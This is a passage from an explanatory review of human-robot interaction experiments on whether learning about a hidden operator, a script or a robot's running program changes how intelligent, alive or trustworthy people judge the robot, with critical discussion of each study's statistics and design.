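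The gap in agency was larger than before, with averages of 2.76 and 0.88, a difference of 1.7 standard deviations. On the question "How intelligent is Robovie?" the averages were 3.50 and 1.42. The larger gap may be due to the interview as much as to any stronger effect of the information, because people who have to justify each answer to an interviewer in person may try harder to stay consistent with what they have read.

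In interviews, 15 of 24 participants who believed that Robovie acted on its own said that it deserved credit for specific ideas. Sixteen of the same 24 said this of Lauren, so in this respect they treated the robot almost like a person. When participants believed that the experimenter was in control, only 3 of 24 credited Robovie with ideas. One participant compared the robot to "the megaphone you speak through rather than the actual person forming the thoughts".

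But 19 of 24 people still said that the controlled robot deserved credit for an overall contribution, and 15 wanted its name on an award. Gary had expected people to give it much less credit. The study took place at a university, where people learn to cite their sources, and one participant argued that you should credit Robovie just as you would list the tools and methods in an experiment. A person can want a robot's name on an award for this reason without believing that the robot has a mind, so such answers are a poor measure of how intelligent people think it is.

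Gary also asked whether it would be unfair to Robovie to leave its name off the award. Sixteen of the 24 people who thought it acted on its own said yes, compared with 8 of the 24 who thought it was under remote control. When Gary asked whether Robovie could experience this unfairness, only 3 and 1 said yes. Ratings of its capacity for emotions were also close to the bottom of the scale in both groups, at 0.88 and 0.17. People attributed very little experience (the capacity to feel) to the robot in the first place, so learning about the operator could not reduce it much.

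Gary had no uninformed group to show whether reading about the operator lowered the ratings or reading that Robovie acted "on its own" raised them, but two details suggest the first. In Gary's first study, 24 adults worked with Robovie themselves, and 20 of them wanted its name on an award, the same proportion as among later participants who read that it acted on its own. In the fourth study, 11 of the 24 people who read that description called Robovie something between a living being and a technology. Gary notes that this agrees with earlier research in which people met Robovie without knowing about its operator. It seems that people who know nothing about a robot like this one usually assume that it acts on its own. The evidence is indirect, though, because working with a robot in person differs in many ways from watching a video of one.

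### Children who learn about the operator

Gary's participants who read about an operator all did so before they saw the robot act, so they had no earlier impression to give up. Weizenbaum's claim is about people who are already impressed. Tozadore, Pinto and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing it in *Wizard of Oz vs autonomous*. According to the summary in *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022), one group of children interacted with a remotely controlled robot and another with an autonomous one. Afterwards, the researchers told the first group about the operator and had them repeat a questionnaire about the robot. These children then rated the robot as less intelligent than they had a few minutes earlier.

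When a study compares an operated robot with an autonomous one, the operated robot usually behaves better. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), people who did craft work with a robot rated its intelligence 3.70 when a person operated it and 3.33 when it ran by itself. They also found working with the operated robot more fluent and trusted it more, perhaps because the operator adapted to each person's way of working. An operator can therefore raise a robot's perceived intelligence by controlling it well, but lower it if people learn that the operator is there. The children in the study by Tozadore and colleagues judged the same encounter twice, so differences in the robot's behaviour can't explain the drop.

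The drop could still have come from repeating the question. When an adult tells a child something new and then asks the same question again, the child may conclude that the first answer was wrong. Only a comparison group that also rated the robot twice could rule this out.

According to Spanier (2019), in *The Illusion of an autonomous social robot in a therapy setting*, therapists who use robots with autistic children prefer a partly autonomous robot with a visible operator. Van Straten and colleagues (2022), in *The wizard and I*, tested how such openness affects children's impressions. In the study, 168 children aged 7 to 10 each interacted once with a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The remote control was open for some children and hidden from others. Independently of this, the robot described itself to some children and not to others.

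Children who knew about the remote control saw the robot as less autonomous and less humanlike. The first result mostly confirms that they had understood the situation, while the second shows that the knowledge changed how they saw the robot. However, it did not change how alive the robot seemed to them, how strongly they felt its social presence, or how close they felt to it and how much they trusted it. (The robot's description of itself had a separate effect, making children see it as less similar to themselves.)

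The experiment could easily have missed a small effect on trust. If about half of the 168 children were in each condition, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.43 standard deviations. It would almost certainly have detected an effect on trust as large as the one Gary found on thinking.

The children may have kept trusting the robot even though they knew it wasn't acting on its own, much as some of ELIZA's users kept confiding in what they knew was a program. But knowing that a person controls the robot also gives a child a good reason to feel close to the speaker, because a real and presumably friendly adult is choosing the words. A question about trust in "the robot" doesn't distinguish trust in the machine from trust in the adult.

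### An announcement that few participants believed

The experiment by Nasir and colleagues seems at first to contradict Gary's. Each of its 29 adult participants teamed up with a humanoid robot called QTrobot to play Connect 4 against a computer program. In this game, players drop coloured tokens into a grid and try to line up four. A human operator controlled QTrobot throughout, using move suggestions from a second program. Just before the game, the robot told 11 participants "I am being controlled by a human" and falsely told 9 others "I am a fully autonomous machine". It told the remaining 9 nothing about who controlled it, so the experiment had an uninformed group, which Gary's experiments lacked.

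Afterwards the participants filled in the Godspeed questionnaire and said how much they trusted the robot. The three groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of its intelligence or likeability, or in their trust. The details of the experiment make it very hard to conclude from this that people don't care whether a person is controlling a robot.

The main problem is that few participants believed the announcement. At the end, Nasir and colleagues asked everyone whether people had controlled the robot or it had been autonomous. Of the 11 who had heard the truth, only 3 thought a person controlled the robot, 3 thought it was autonomous and 5 were unsure. Of the 9 who had heard that it was autonomous, 4 thought a person controlled it. Belief in an operator was more common among those who had heard the lie than among those who had heard the truth. The experiment tested the effect of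 an announcement that did not give the two groups the different beliefs the researchers intended.

This may be partly because the robot itself made the announcement. An autonomous machine could easily play a recorded sentence saying that a person controls it, so the announcement is weak evidence of an operator. Gary's participants instead read an account that presented the operator as a fact about an earlier study, and saw a photograph of the room where the operator sat.

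The groups were also very small, with 9 and 11 people. At the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest effect that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. For these groups that is 1.26, or about 1.3 after a correction for small samples. Even if everybody had believed the announcement, an effect of one standard deviation, like the one Gary found for thinking, would have had only slightly better than an even chance of reaching significance.

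Disbelief makes the effect much harder to detect. Suppose that learning about an operator lowers ratings by a full standard deviation in people who believe it and has no effect on anyone else. If only 3 of the 11 people in a group believe it, the group's average falls by 3/11 of a standard deviation, or 0.27. An experiment of this size would detect such a difference less than one time in ten, and detecting it reliably would have required more than 200 people in each group. We would therefore expect the result that Nasir and colleagues found whether or not Gary's effect were real.

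Nasir and colleagues also grouped the participants by what they believed about the robot instead of what it had told them. Twelve thought it was autonomous, 9 thought a person controlled it and 8 were unsure. Those who thought a person controlled it followed its suggestions less often than those who were unsure, but the researchers found no other significant differences. These groups are just as small, and participants were sorted by their own beliefs rather than assigned at random. Someone who found the robot clumsy, for example, might have concluded from this that it was autonomous, or that its operator was slow. The researchers' suggestion that studies may not always need to hide the operator may be true, but an experiment with 29 people can't establish it.

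Participants' behaviour did differ in some ways. After the game, the robot asked them to prove that they were human. They gave fuller answers if the robot had claimed to be autonomous than if it had said a person was controlling it (p = 0.039). This is plausible, since it is odd to have to prove to another human that you are human, and people may play along with what the robot says even if they don't believe it. But this was one significant result among many comparisons.

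Nasir and colleagues also report two differences in how often people accepted the robot's advice, though both fall just short of significance at the 5% level. In the second round, which the robot's team was bound to lose, people followed a robot that had said it was autonomous less often than a silent one. In the third, they followed a robot that had announced its operator less often than a silent one. The test statistics are 3.76 and 3.69, and the threshold for comparing two groups is 3.84.

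### Captions on robot videos

Most people see humanoid robots in videos, which often don't mention an operator, and viewers can't easily tell from the footage whether there is one. Li, Dendo and colleagues (2026), in *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?*, showed 50 people eight clips of a humanoid robot in conversation. In some clips a person supplied the robot's speech, facial expressions and gestures, and in others an AI system did so with the same cloned voice and face. Viewers rated each clip from −10 (AI) to 10 (human). The average ratings for the two kinds of clip differed by 0.34 points, small enough for the researchers to treat them as practically equivalent. The clips lasted between 5 and 40 seconds, and the difference might be easier to detect in a longer conversation.

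A caption could tell viewers that a person is controlling a robot when they can't tell from the video. Nakajima (2026) tested this in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* with 9,341 people in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Each person watched 12 videos of robots doing tasks such as stacking blocks or unwrapping sweets. Half of the experiment was about remote control, and half was about computer-generated footage. One group saw the videos without explanation. The other saw captions such as "The movement of the arm is actively remote controlled by a human operator", and then answered whether a person was controlling the robot.

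Without captions, 52.4% of the answers were right, barely better than chance. The captions raised this by only 2.9 percentage points. For videos of remotely controlled robots, where the caption plainly gave the answer, Nakajima's figures imply that correct answers rose from 65% to about 71%, so nearly three in ten were still wrong. Some viewers presumably didn't read the caption, while others may have read it but trusted their own impression of the video. The disbelief in the Connect 4 experiment therefore doesn't seem to be a fluke of one small study, and a written disclosure doesn't necessarily prevent it.

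Nakajima asked only about what the robot could do, not about thinking, planning or feeling. Without captions, 35.0% of answers overestimated the range of tasks the robot could manage, and 43.5% overestimated how well it would cope outside a laboratory. Captions reduced these figures by 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points. The sample was large enough to make these small changes statistically clear. If only a few viewers took in the captions, the change in those viewers must have been larger than the average change.

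However, these figures don't isolate the effect of learning about an operator, because the analysis of capability combines two kinds of caption. Some disclosed that the robot was remotely controlled, while others explained that it perceived its surroundings and made its own decisions. The second kind might even raise a viewer's estimate of the robot's capability.

At the end of the survey, everyone watched three more videos without captions. People who had seen captions earlier were still better at recognising remote control, by 2.8 percentage points, but their estimates of what the robots could do no longer differed measurably from those of people who had never seen a caption. Nakajima concludes that disclosures have to be repeated, or stay on the screen, to change what people expect of robots in general.

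## Learning that the behaviour was programmed in advance

When people learn that a robot follows a script, they learn that it has no hidden operator to credit and that it would have said the same thing to anyone. Most research on this kind of reveal involves children, and for years it seemed to show that children don't much care how a robot works. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, reviewed three studies that pointed this way, then ran an experiment with a very different result.

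### Children who saw how a robot worked

In the summer of 2001, 60 children, most of them aged 8 to 13, visited MIT to meet Kismet and another research robot, Cog. Cog had a humanoid upper body, followed people with its cameras and copied their arm movements. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, describes what happened when 30 of the children learned how Cog did this. Each child first played with Cog alone. Then its chief developer, Brian Scassellati, showed them the computers that ran it and a monitor showing its camera feed, and let them control its movements.

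The researchers had expected this to change the children's sense that Cog was sentient, but it had "very little visible effect". A nine-year-old they call Blair had said that Cog was happy and perhaps shy. One of Cog's arms was not working, and after controlling the robot from a computer, Blair said that losing the arm had probably hurt its feelings. She had earlier called Cog alive because it moved on its own, so a researcher pointed out that this time she had been moving it. "This time it felt more alive," she answered. Turkle and colleagues compare the explanation to telling a child that a best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses and chemical reactions, which may be accurate but has no bearing on the friendship.

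The paper describes the study as exploratory and qualitative, not experimental. It had no comparison group, and the families had volunteered for a study about robots. The paper is also inconsistent about how the children responded to the explanation. It describes nearly all of them as uninterested in the mechanism, but elsewhere reports that they found the explanation interesting and sometimes compelling. Cog also did not follow a script. Blair correctly guessed that it was looking at her because of her brightly coloured shirt, so the explanation confirmed that the robot was responding to her.

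Bumby and Dautenhahn (1999) came closer to showing children that a robot's behaviour was scripted. According to a summary by van Straten and colleagues, the children watched the robot being programmed and heard how it worked, yet still attributed feelings and free will to it. But they talked about the robot in groups, where one confident child can easily influence the others, and Bumby and Dautenhahn thought the group setting might have affected the findings.

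The remaining study was a proper experiment, but it tested the effect of how adults talk about a robot. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues had 22 children aged 3 to 7 play a sorting game with Tega, a fluffy robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. Another experimenter introduced Tega either as a friend ("You two are going to play a game together") or as a machine ("You are going to play a game with it"). The children's answers about the robot did not differ between the groups. Overall, 74% said that it could think, 70% said that it could be sad, and all said that it could be happy.

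The machine introduction didn't explain how Tega worked, so the experiment didn't test the effect of learning its mechanism. With about 11 children in each group, it could also reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. Children who had heard the machine introduction looked at Tega more than the other children did while viewing odd pictures with it (46% of the time against 34%), but less during one of its turns in the game (20% against 49%). Kory Westlund and colleagues think gaze may reveal views of the robot that children don't express in words. These two differences could also be chance, since they were barely significant and the study made many comparisons.

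### Fourteen interruptions

Van Straten and colleagues thought that earlier studies had given children the wrong kind of information. In their experiment, 144 Dutch children aged 8 to 9 each spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot, which chatted with them, mimed sports for them to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside each child and interrupted 14 times. She told a randomly chosen half of the children what robots lack and how Nao's behaviour had been programmed, and told the other half unrelated facts.

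| What Nao had just done | Information about the robot | Unrelated information |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the child's favourite colour | Robots are machines and don't like or dislike anything | There are more colours than anyone could think of |
| Told a riddle | Someone put the riddle into Nao's computer, and robots can't think on their own | Many riddles have a funny made-up word as the answer |
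| Said that people are happy when they win | Nao is plastic and wires and feels nothing | Dutch football fans dress up in orange |
| Told a story | The story was already in Nao's computer, and Nao can't respond to whatever comes to the child's mind | Fairy tales often feature dragons, wizards and witches |
| Danced | Someone put the rules of the dance into Nao's computer | There are many kinds of dance on television |

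The two sets of texts were almost equally long, at 512 and 514 words, and the robot said the same things to everyone.

The experimenter also demonstrated some of the robot's limits. When Nao asked about fries and pancakes, she told the child to answer with something else, such as pizza, and Nao couldn't respond properly. Later she turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it still pointed to where the child should have been. These demonstrations showed children what it means for a robot to have only stored lines.

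However, the experimenter told children that the computer inside Nao determined everything it did, and didn't mention that an assistant in the room was controlling it remotely. Most of the children didn't notice the assistant's role.

Afterwards a different researcher interviewed each child, who rated statements about Nao from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely"). The researchers measured anthropomorphism with two sets of statements, one about mental capacities and one adapted from the Godspeed questionnaire.

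| Measure and example statement | Information about the robot | Unrelated information | Gap in standard deviations | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental capacities: "Nao can think for itself" | 1.60 | 3.53 | 2.98 | 69% |
| Adapted Godspeed: "Nao is a kind of person" | 2.22 | 3.53 | 2.15 | 54% |
| Animacy: "Nao is alive" | 1.79 | 2.95 | 1.35 | 32% |
| Similarity: "Nao is like me" | 1.89 | 2.74 | 1.19 | 26% |
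| Trust: "I feel that Nao is honest" | 3.89 | 4.33 | 0.58 | 8% |
| Social presence: "it felt as though Nao was a real person" | 3.46 | 3.78 | 0.37 | 3% |
| Closeness: "Nao is a friend" | 3.75 | 3.89 | 0.19 | 1% |

The last column gives partial eta squared, the effect size that van Straten and colleagues report. It is the share of the variation in children's scores associated with the kind of information they heard. All the gaps except the one for closeness are statistically significant, and the largest effect is about three times the size of the one Gary found for thinking when adults read about a hidden operator.

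The children also placed Nao on a nine-point line between a picture of two people (1) and a picture of a machine (9). Those who had heard about the robot averaged 6.00 and the others 5.03. An adult had repeatedly told the first group that Nao was a machine, yet their average was only one point to the machine side of the middle. Nao's looks may have influenced them, because it has a head, arms and legs, and the machine in the picture was a laptop.

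Van Straten and colleagues conclude from the closeness result that children's feelings of friendship don't depend on what they think a robot is. This is plausible, because children of this age also grow close to animals, television characters and imaginary companions. But the experiment was too small to establish that closeness stayed the same. The data are compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of about half a standard deviation, almost as large as the drop in trust.

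### Whether the children only repeated what they had heard

In many of the 14 interruptions, the experimenter denied that Nao had some capacity, and some of these denials gave children the answers to the questionnaire. The four statements about mental capacities are that Nao chooses what it does, can be happy and angry, knows that it is a robot, and can think for itself. The experimenter had told the children that Nao couldn't choose what to do, couldn't be happy or sad, and couldn't think, about itself or anything else. A child who remembered this could give low ratings without having changed their mind about Nao. This measure also showed by far the largest gap.

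Van Straten and colleagues knew of the overlap and used the adapted Godspeed statements to check whether it explained the result. The gap on these statements was still more than two standard deviations. But the check is only partly convincing, because one of the four statements is "Nao is like a machine", which the experimenter had said in almost the same words. Another is that Nao remembers talking with the child, and the experimenter had ended by saying that Nao didn't even know they were there.

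The animacy results are better evidence. All four animacy statements are about whether Nao is alive or can die, and the experimenter mentioned neither in the 14 interruptions. The children had to infer that Nao was not alive, although that isn't a large step from "plastic and wires". The experimenter also said nothing about honesty or keeping secrets, the subject of two of the trust statements, but the drop in trust may have a different cause. Nao never mentioned its own limits, and the researchers suggest that children may have felt it was hiding something from them.

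The gaps are generally largest for the statements closest to what the experimenter said. We would expect this if the children were repeating her words, but also if they believed her, because being convinced that Nao can't think affects answers about whether it can think much more directly than answers about whether it is a friend. The children remembered the information well, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

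The researchers argue that children had little reason to give socially desirable answers, because the questions weren't sensitive and had no obviously desirable answer. This is hard to accept for questions an adult had just answered for them, even if a different adult was now asking. A stronger reply is that children who only wanted to agree with the experimenter's view of Nao would probably have placed it much nearer the laptop and been more reluctant to call it a friend.

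To find out more, a researcher could give children the chance to tell Nao a secret instead of asking them whether it could keep one.

### Facts about the program and denials of a mind

Van Straten and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the earlier ones to how children think about robots. A child can believe that people built and control a robot and also that it has a mind, so learning that people made it gives the child no reason to think it has no feelings. Only a statement about whether the robot thinks or feels can contradict that belief.

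The interviews about Tega support the first part of this explanation. Of the children who answered, 84% (16 of 19) said that a person had made the robot, and 74% (14 of 19) said that it could think. If the same 19 children answered both questions, at least 11 gave both answers. One girl said that a robot could think only "if you make it with brains", so for her, a robot's maker could give it a mind.

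But the 2020 experiment doesn't test whether denials work where facts about the mechanism fail, because the same children heard both. In five of the 14 interruptions, they heard that Nao's computer contains its riddle, story, dance or answers, or that the computer determines what Nao does. In several of these, a denial came in the next sentence. The children also saw Nao fail to cope with an unexpected answer and talk to an empty space. Any of these could have lowered the ratings. To separate their effects, researchers would need one group that hears only where the riddle, story and dance came from, another that hears only that Nao can't think or feel, and a third that hears unrelated facts.

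The closest comparison so far is between separate experiments. *The wizard and I* also tested a Nao with children of about the same age. Seeing that a person controlled the robot made it seem less humanlike to them, but did not measurably change how alive it seemed or how much they trusted it. In the 2020 experiment, both perceived aliveness and trust fell. This fits the idea that denials have a stronger effect than facts about the mechanism, but the experiments differed in other ways, and seeing an operator is different from learning that a robot follows a stored script.

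Differences in measurement may also explain part of the contrast with the earlier studies, as van Straten and colleagues acknowledge. Children who met Tega could answer each question only with yes or no, while Blair and the others at MIT talked freely. A child who is first certain that a robot is alive and later thinks it is a little bit alive may say "yes" both times, but a five-point scale can record the change.

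Facts about a mechanism also differ in how much they imply about what the machine can do. A child who is told "People built this robot" learns little about its abilities. A child who is told "It can only say what is already in its computer" can infer that the robot can't answer an unexpected remark, and can confirm this immediately by saying something like "pizza". The second fact might therefore affect children even if the first doesn't.

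### A robot that describes its own limits

In 2020, the researchers had the experimenter give the information because children would find her more credible than the robot, and because a robot explaining its own lack of self-awareness would appear to know something about itself. In a later experiment by the same Amsterdam research group, *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told some of the 276 children, aged 8 to 10, that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. These children felt less close to the robot and trusted it less than the children who were not told this.

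The adults who played Connect 4 in the experiment by Nasir and colleagues mostly didn't believe the robot when it said a human was controlling it. The children may have been more willing to believe what a robot told them. People may also find it easier to believe a machine that says it is a machine than one that says a hidden person is controlling it.

The drop in closeness contradicts the 2020 result, possibly only because the new experiment was larger. If its groups were of equal size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.34 standard deviations, while the 2020 experiment had the same chance only for a difference of about 0.47. The source of the information may also matter, because a child may find it more hurtful to hear that a robot has no feelings from the robot itself than from an adult sitting next to it.

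*Transparent robots* also reports a mediation analysis, the method Gary used to link agency to credit. The degree to which the children anthropomorphised the robot statistically accounted for effects on both closeness and trust, while their sense of its similarity to themselves accounted for an effect on closeness only. This suggests that children's feelings of friendship depend partly on what they think a robot is. But the order of events is as uncertain as in Gary's analysis, because the children might have come to like the robot less first and then seen it as less human.

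The children did not turn against the robot in either experiment. In 2020, even those who had heard all 14 explanations rated their closeness to the robot and their trust in it well above the middle of the scale on average. Van Straten's dissertation, *The next best friend?*, concludes that such openness can somewhat change how children relate to a robot but does not prevent them from forming a relationship with it.

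### Children who write the program themselves

Weizenbaum imagined an observer who loses respect for a program on realising "I could have written that". Children in robotics classes write the robot's program themselves. They choose the commands, press a button and watch the robot carry them out, so they know where its behaviour came from better than someone who has only read a description.

In *Mental state attribution to educational robots* (Gena and Capecchi, 2023), 24 primary school children spent two hours at the University of Turin programming mBot, a small wheeled robot. They worked in pairs, assembling blocks of commands on a tablet to make it move, show drawings on a panel of lights and avoid obstacles. They then answered 25 questions about its mind, such as whether it can think, get angry or make a wish. "No" scored 0, "a little" 1 and "a lot" 2. Children from another class, who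 had spent their lesson coding in a Minecraft tutorial, answered the same questions after seeing a short description and pictures of mBot.

| Kind of mental state | Programmed mBot | Saw only a description and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing and thinking | 1.07 | 0.48 |
| Desires and intentions | 1.05 | 0.46 |
| Perception | 1.04 | 0.58 |
| Emotions | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Imagination | 0.69 | 0.23 |

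The children who had programmed the robot rated it higher on every kind of mental state. About a third of their answers were "no", compared with 70% in the other class. Eleven of the 21 who answered the question said mBot could be happy "a lot".

The study does not show that programming the robot raised these ratings. Only one class had encountered mBot in person, and a robot that drives around a table is more impressive than a photograph of one. The children had also enjoyed themselves, and 95% strongly agreed that they wanted more lessons like this. The study did not assign children to the two activities at random or measure their opinions of the robot beforehand. Gena and Capecchi used a paired t-test, which is meant for matched measurements, but the two sets of answers came from different children. The class that programmed mBot also left more than a quarter of the questions unanswered.

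The lesson may have encouraged some of the answers. The instructors taught children about conditions in a program with the example of what happens if mBot "sees" an obstacle less than 20 centimetres away. A child who has just learned to program with this word has good reason to agree that the robot can see. The answer is also correct in the sense that mBot detects obstacles with an ultrasonic sensor.

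The Turin result makes it unlikely that writing a robot's program reliably stops children from seeing a mind in it. These children knew that the robot was following their commands, and many still credited it with understanding. Gena and Capecchi call their findings preliminary and recommend measuring children's views before and after. A good comparison group would play with an identical robot that somebody else had programmed, so that both groups had the same contact with the robot but only one learned to program it.

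Druga, Williams and colleagues, in *How smart are the smart toys?*, came closer to a controlled test of hands-on experience, though their participants drove a robot instead of programming it. They asked 23 parents and 30 children aged 4 to 10 to rate the intelligence of a mouse and a small toy robot, Cozmo, in videos of each finding its way through a maze. Half of the participants steered a Cozmo through a similar maze before giving their ratings, using the view from its camera, and the other half did so afterwards. The order made no difference to their answers.

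Steering Cozmo shows people how little it can see and how hard a maze is from its position. But it doesn't show them how the robot in the videos chose its turns, as a mechanism reveal would. The participants' explanations are more informative. Of the parents, 39% described the robot by what kind of thing it was or what controlled it, for example by saying that somebody had programmed it. Nobody explained the mouse's behaviour this way. Mental abilities such as memory came up in 35% of the parents' descriptions of the robot. These adults evidently already had the idea of a program without any reveal, and many still found mental language useful for a robot.

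The word "program" may also affect what children expect of a robot before it does anything. Parsonage, Horton and Read (2020), in *Designing Experiments for Children and Robots*, showed 43 children aged 7 to 9 a switched-off humanoid robot called Poppy. One group was introduced to it as a robot that needed programming and wrote down things it could be programmed to do. The other was introduced to "Poppy", a team member, and wrote down things she could learn to do. Ideas that required intelligence or learning, such as driving a car or learning a language, made up 14% of the suggestions in the first group and 35% in the second. Only the second group suggested anything emotional, such as being friendly.

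However, the two groups were answering different questions. People name different things when asked what a robot could learn than when asked what it could be programmed to do, even if their opinion of the robot is the same. The introduction as a team member also gave the robot a name and a gender. And the children worked in groups of three to six and could borrow one another's ideas, so the 187 suggestions are not independent. Parsonage and colleagues show that the introduction changes what children propose, but not that the idea of a program makes a robot seem less intelligent.

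### Adults who hear that a robot follows commands

Few researchers seem to have told adults that a robot was scripted and then asked them to rate its intelligence. A study by Stenzel and colleagues, summarised by Kory Westlund and colleagues, comes fairly close. Some participants were told that a humanoid robot was an active, intelligent agent, and others that it was a mechanical and electronic device merely following commands. The first group attributed more intentionality to it. But the first description calls the robot intelligent and the second belittles it with "merely", so participants may partly have been repeating what they had been told, as the children in van Straten's study may have done.

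Adults also tend to assume that somebody programmed a robot, as Gary's participants did when they credited Robovie's programmer, so they may learn nothing new from being told that it is programmed. In a useful experiment, participants would learn something more specific, such as that somebody had fixed every line before the conversation began and that the robot would have said the same things whatever they answered.

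## Showing people the algorithm while it runs

A robot that runs on an algorithm, unlike a scripted one, chooses its actions as it goes along, so researchers can show people each choice as the robot makes it. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) found in *What Does the Robot Think?* that people who could see a robot's choices were more likely than others to say it was thinking. If Weizenbaum was right, seeing the choices should instead have made them think less of the robot.

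The three researchers had expected the opposite. In an earlier paper, *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (2016), they asked whether a robot seems "less intelligent in the folk sense" once we understand how it works. They worried that this might make a companion robot worse company, because people's sense of companionship depends on how much agency they see in the robot.

### A robot with six drives

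The robot in the experiment, R5, is a small tracked vehicle with exposed wiring and a moving head that carries an ultrasonic range finder and a heat sensor. It moves around a pen looking for people. Its program, a reactive planner, repeatedly chooses what to do next from a set of options instead of planning a long sequence of moves in advance. Each option, or "drive", has a priority and a condition that must hold before the robot can act on it.

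| Drive, highest priority first | Condition | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | It is near an obstacle and has gone long enough without sleeping | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for example because R5 is stuck | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
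| Detect Human | R5 has travelled some way since it last found a person, is near an obstacle and senses heat | Moves about and flashes coloured lights |
| Emergency Avoid | Infrared sensors at its corners pick up a close obstacle | Backs up a little and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | Nothing else is going on | Drives around, steering away from obstacles |

Suppose R5 is roaming and comes too close to a wall. This triggers the Emergency Avoid drive, which outranks Roam, so the robot stops roaming, reverses and turns. If it senses heat there and hasn't found anyone for a while, Detect Human takes over. The lights are meant to make a person move in front of the robot, because a moving warm body keeps setting off the heat sensor, which confirms that someone is there. Sleep is a special case because its priority starts very low and rises steadily until the robot has slept.

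The display showed the drives as labelled boxes next to the video of the robot. Whenever R5 acted on a drive, that drive's box lit up. The display left out the smaller steps within each drive, and nobody explained the diagram to the viewers.

### What people said about R5

Forty-five people, most of them graduates, watched a five-minute video of R5 in its pen with one of the researchers. Twenty-two saw only the video and 23 also saw the display. Wortham and colleagues matched the two groups for gender and for the number of programmers instead of assigning people purely at random. The participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. A researcher who didn't know which group each participant was in scored these answers from 0 to 6.

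The display helped people understand the robot, raising their average understanding score from 1.86 to 3.39. Of the 23 people who saw it, 15 (65%) said R5 was thinking, compared with 8 of the 22 (36%) who didn't. But the two groups rated its intelligence almost the same, at 2.74 and 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 5.

An article in The Conversation about the experiment reported that the second group were "twice as sure" that the robot was thinking. But the question allowed only yes or no, so it measured how many people said yes, not how sure they were. The evidence for a difference between the groups is also weaker than the article suggests. Wortham and colleagues report p = 0.050, exactly at the usual threshold, but they used a test designed for comparing averages. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers of yes-or-no answers, gives about 0.08.

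Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, repeated the experiment with the robot physically present. Fifty-five adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched R5 for at least three minutes. The researchers turned on a large screen beside the pen for some periods and left it off for others. In a paper with the same main title, Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) used a phone as the display, showing the drives next to the robot in the camera image. In the table, the first number in each pair is for people without the display and the second is for people with it.

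| | Video (2016) | Robot present (2017) | Phone display (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 / 23 | 28 / 27 | 23 / 22 |
| Said R5 was thinking | 36% / 65% | 46% / 56% | 52% / 50% |
| Intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 / 2.74 | 2.96 / 3.15 | 3.17 / 3.14 |
| Understanding (0 to 6) | 1.86 / 3.39 | 1.89 / 3.52 | not scored |

Understanding improved by the same amount at the science centre as in the video experiment, but the display's effect on whether people said R5 was thinking shrank and then disappeared. Across all three experiments, 57% of people with a display and 45% of those without one said it was. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time, so the display may not have made people more likely to say so.

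The result for intelligence is firmer. If we treat the three rating scales as equivalent and combine them, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about a quarter of a point to a rise of about 0.4 points. So seeing R5's choices didn't lower its perceived intelligence by anything close to the full standard deviation that Gary found for thinking when people read about a hidden operator. Seeing the choices didn't clearly raise perceived intelligence either, although Rotsidis and colleagues say the earlier work found "a higher respect for the system's intelligence".

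R5 is an imperfect test of Weizenbaum's claim, because his observer understands the program completely and these viewers didn't. One participant with a science or engineering degree, who had seen the display, thought R5 might be making a 3D map and preparing to throw something into a bucket. Wortham reports in his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, that people's accounts of the robot averaged no more than 59% of the possible score in any of his experiments.

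*The Muttering Robot* (Wortham and Rogers, 2017) describes one of these experiments, in which a robot announced its choices aloud. Speech improved people's understanding about as much as the visual display did. According to the thesis, speech also made people watching on video much more confident that they understood the robot. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones.

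Wortham also found that people rated R5 as more intelligent and more likeable when it had a simple bee-like cover, although it behaved almost exactly as before. But the cover drew their attention away from the display, so the display helped them less.

### What people may have meant by "thinking"

Someone who has just watched a series of boxes light up inside a robot's program could easily say the robot is "thinking" in the loose sense that people say a slow computer is thinking. The questionnaire had no question about what people meant by the word.

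Wortham and colleagues offer two explanations. People often assume that moving around a room is easy, so the number of steps may have surprised the viewers. And in everyday language, people may reserve "intelligent" for conscious decisions, which would explain why more viewers thought R5 was thinking but didn't rate it as more intelligent. If so, they were crediting R5 with something that needn't be conscious, which is close to what "processing" means. But the researchers also note that the intelligence ratings were middling and varied widely, perhaps because people aren't sure what "intelligence" means when applied to a machine.

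In the phone experiment, people who used the app rated R5 as more alive (3.27 against 2.39), more lively (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). Rotsidis and colleagues think this is because the app shows that the planner keeps choosing actions even when the robot seems stuck, so a robot that is standing still looks busy. Only these 3 of the 11 ratings differed significantly, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

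The app users don't seem to have seen R5 as more of a person. Several people without the app called the robot "he", but none of the app users did. One app user described R5 as "registering programmed behaviours" and connecting them to its surroundings. This fits the weaker sense of "thinking" better than the stronger one, though a few remarks aren't enough to be sure. Asking the same participants whether a washing machine thinks would help show how loosely each of them uses the word.

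### A mood meter that scored single words

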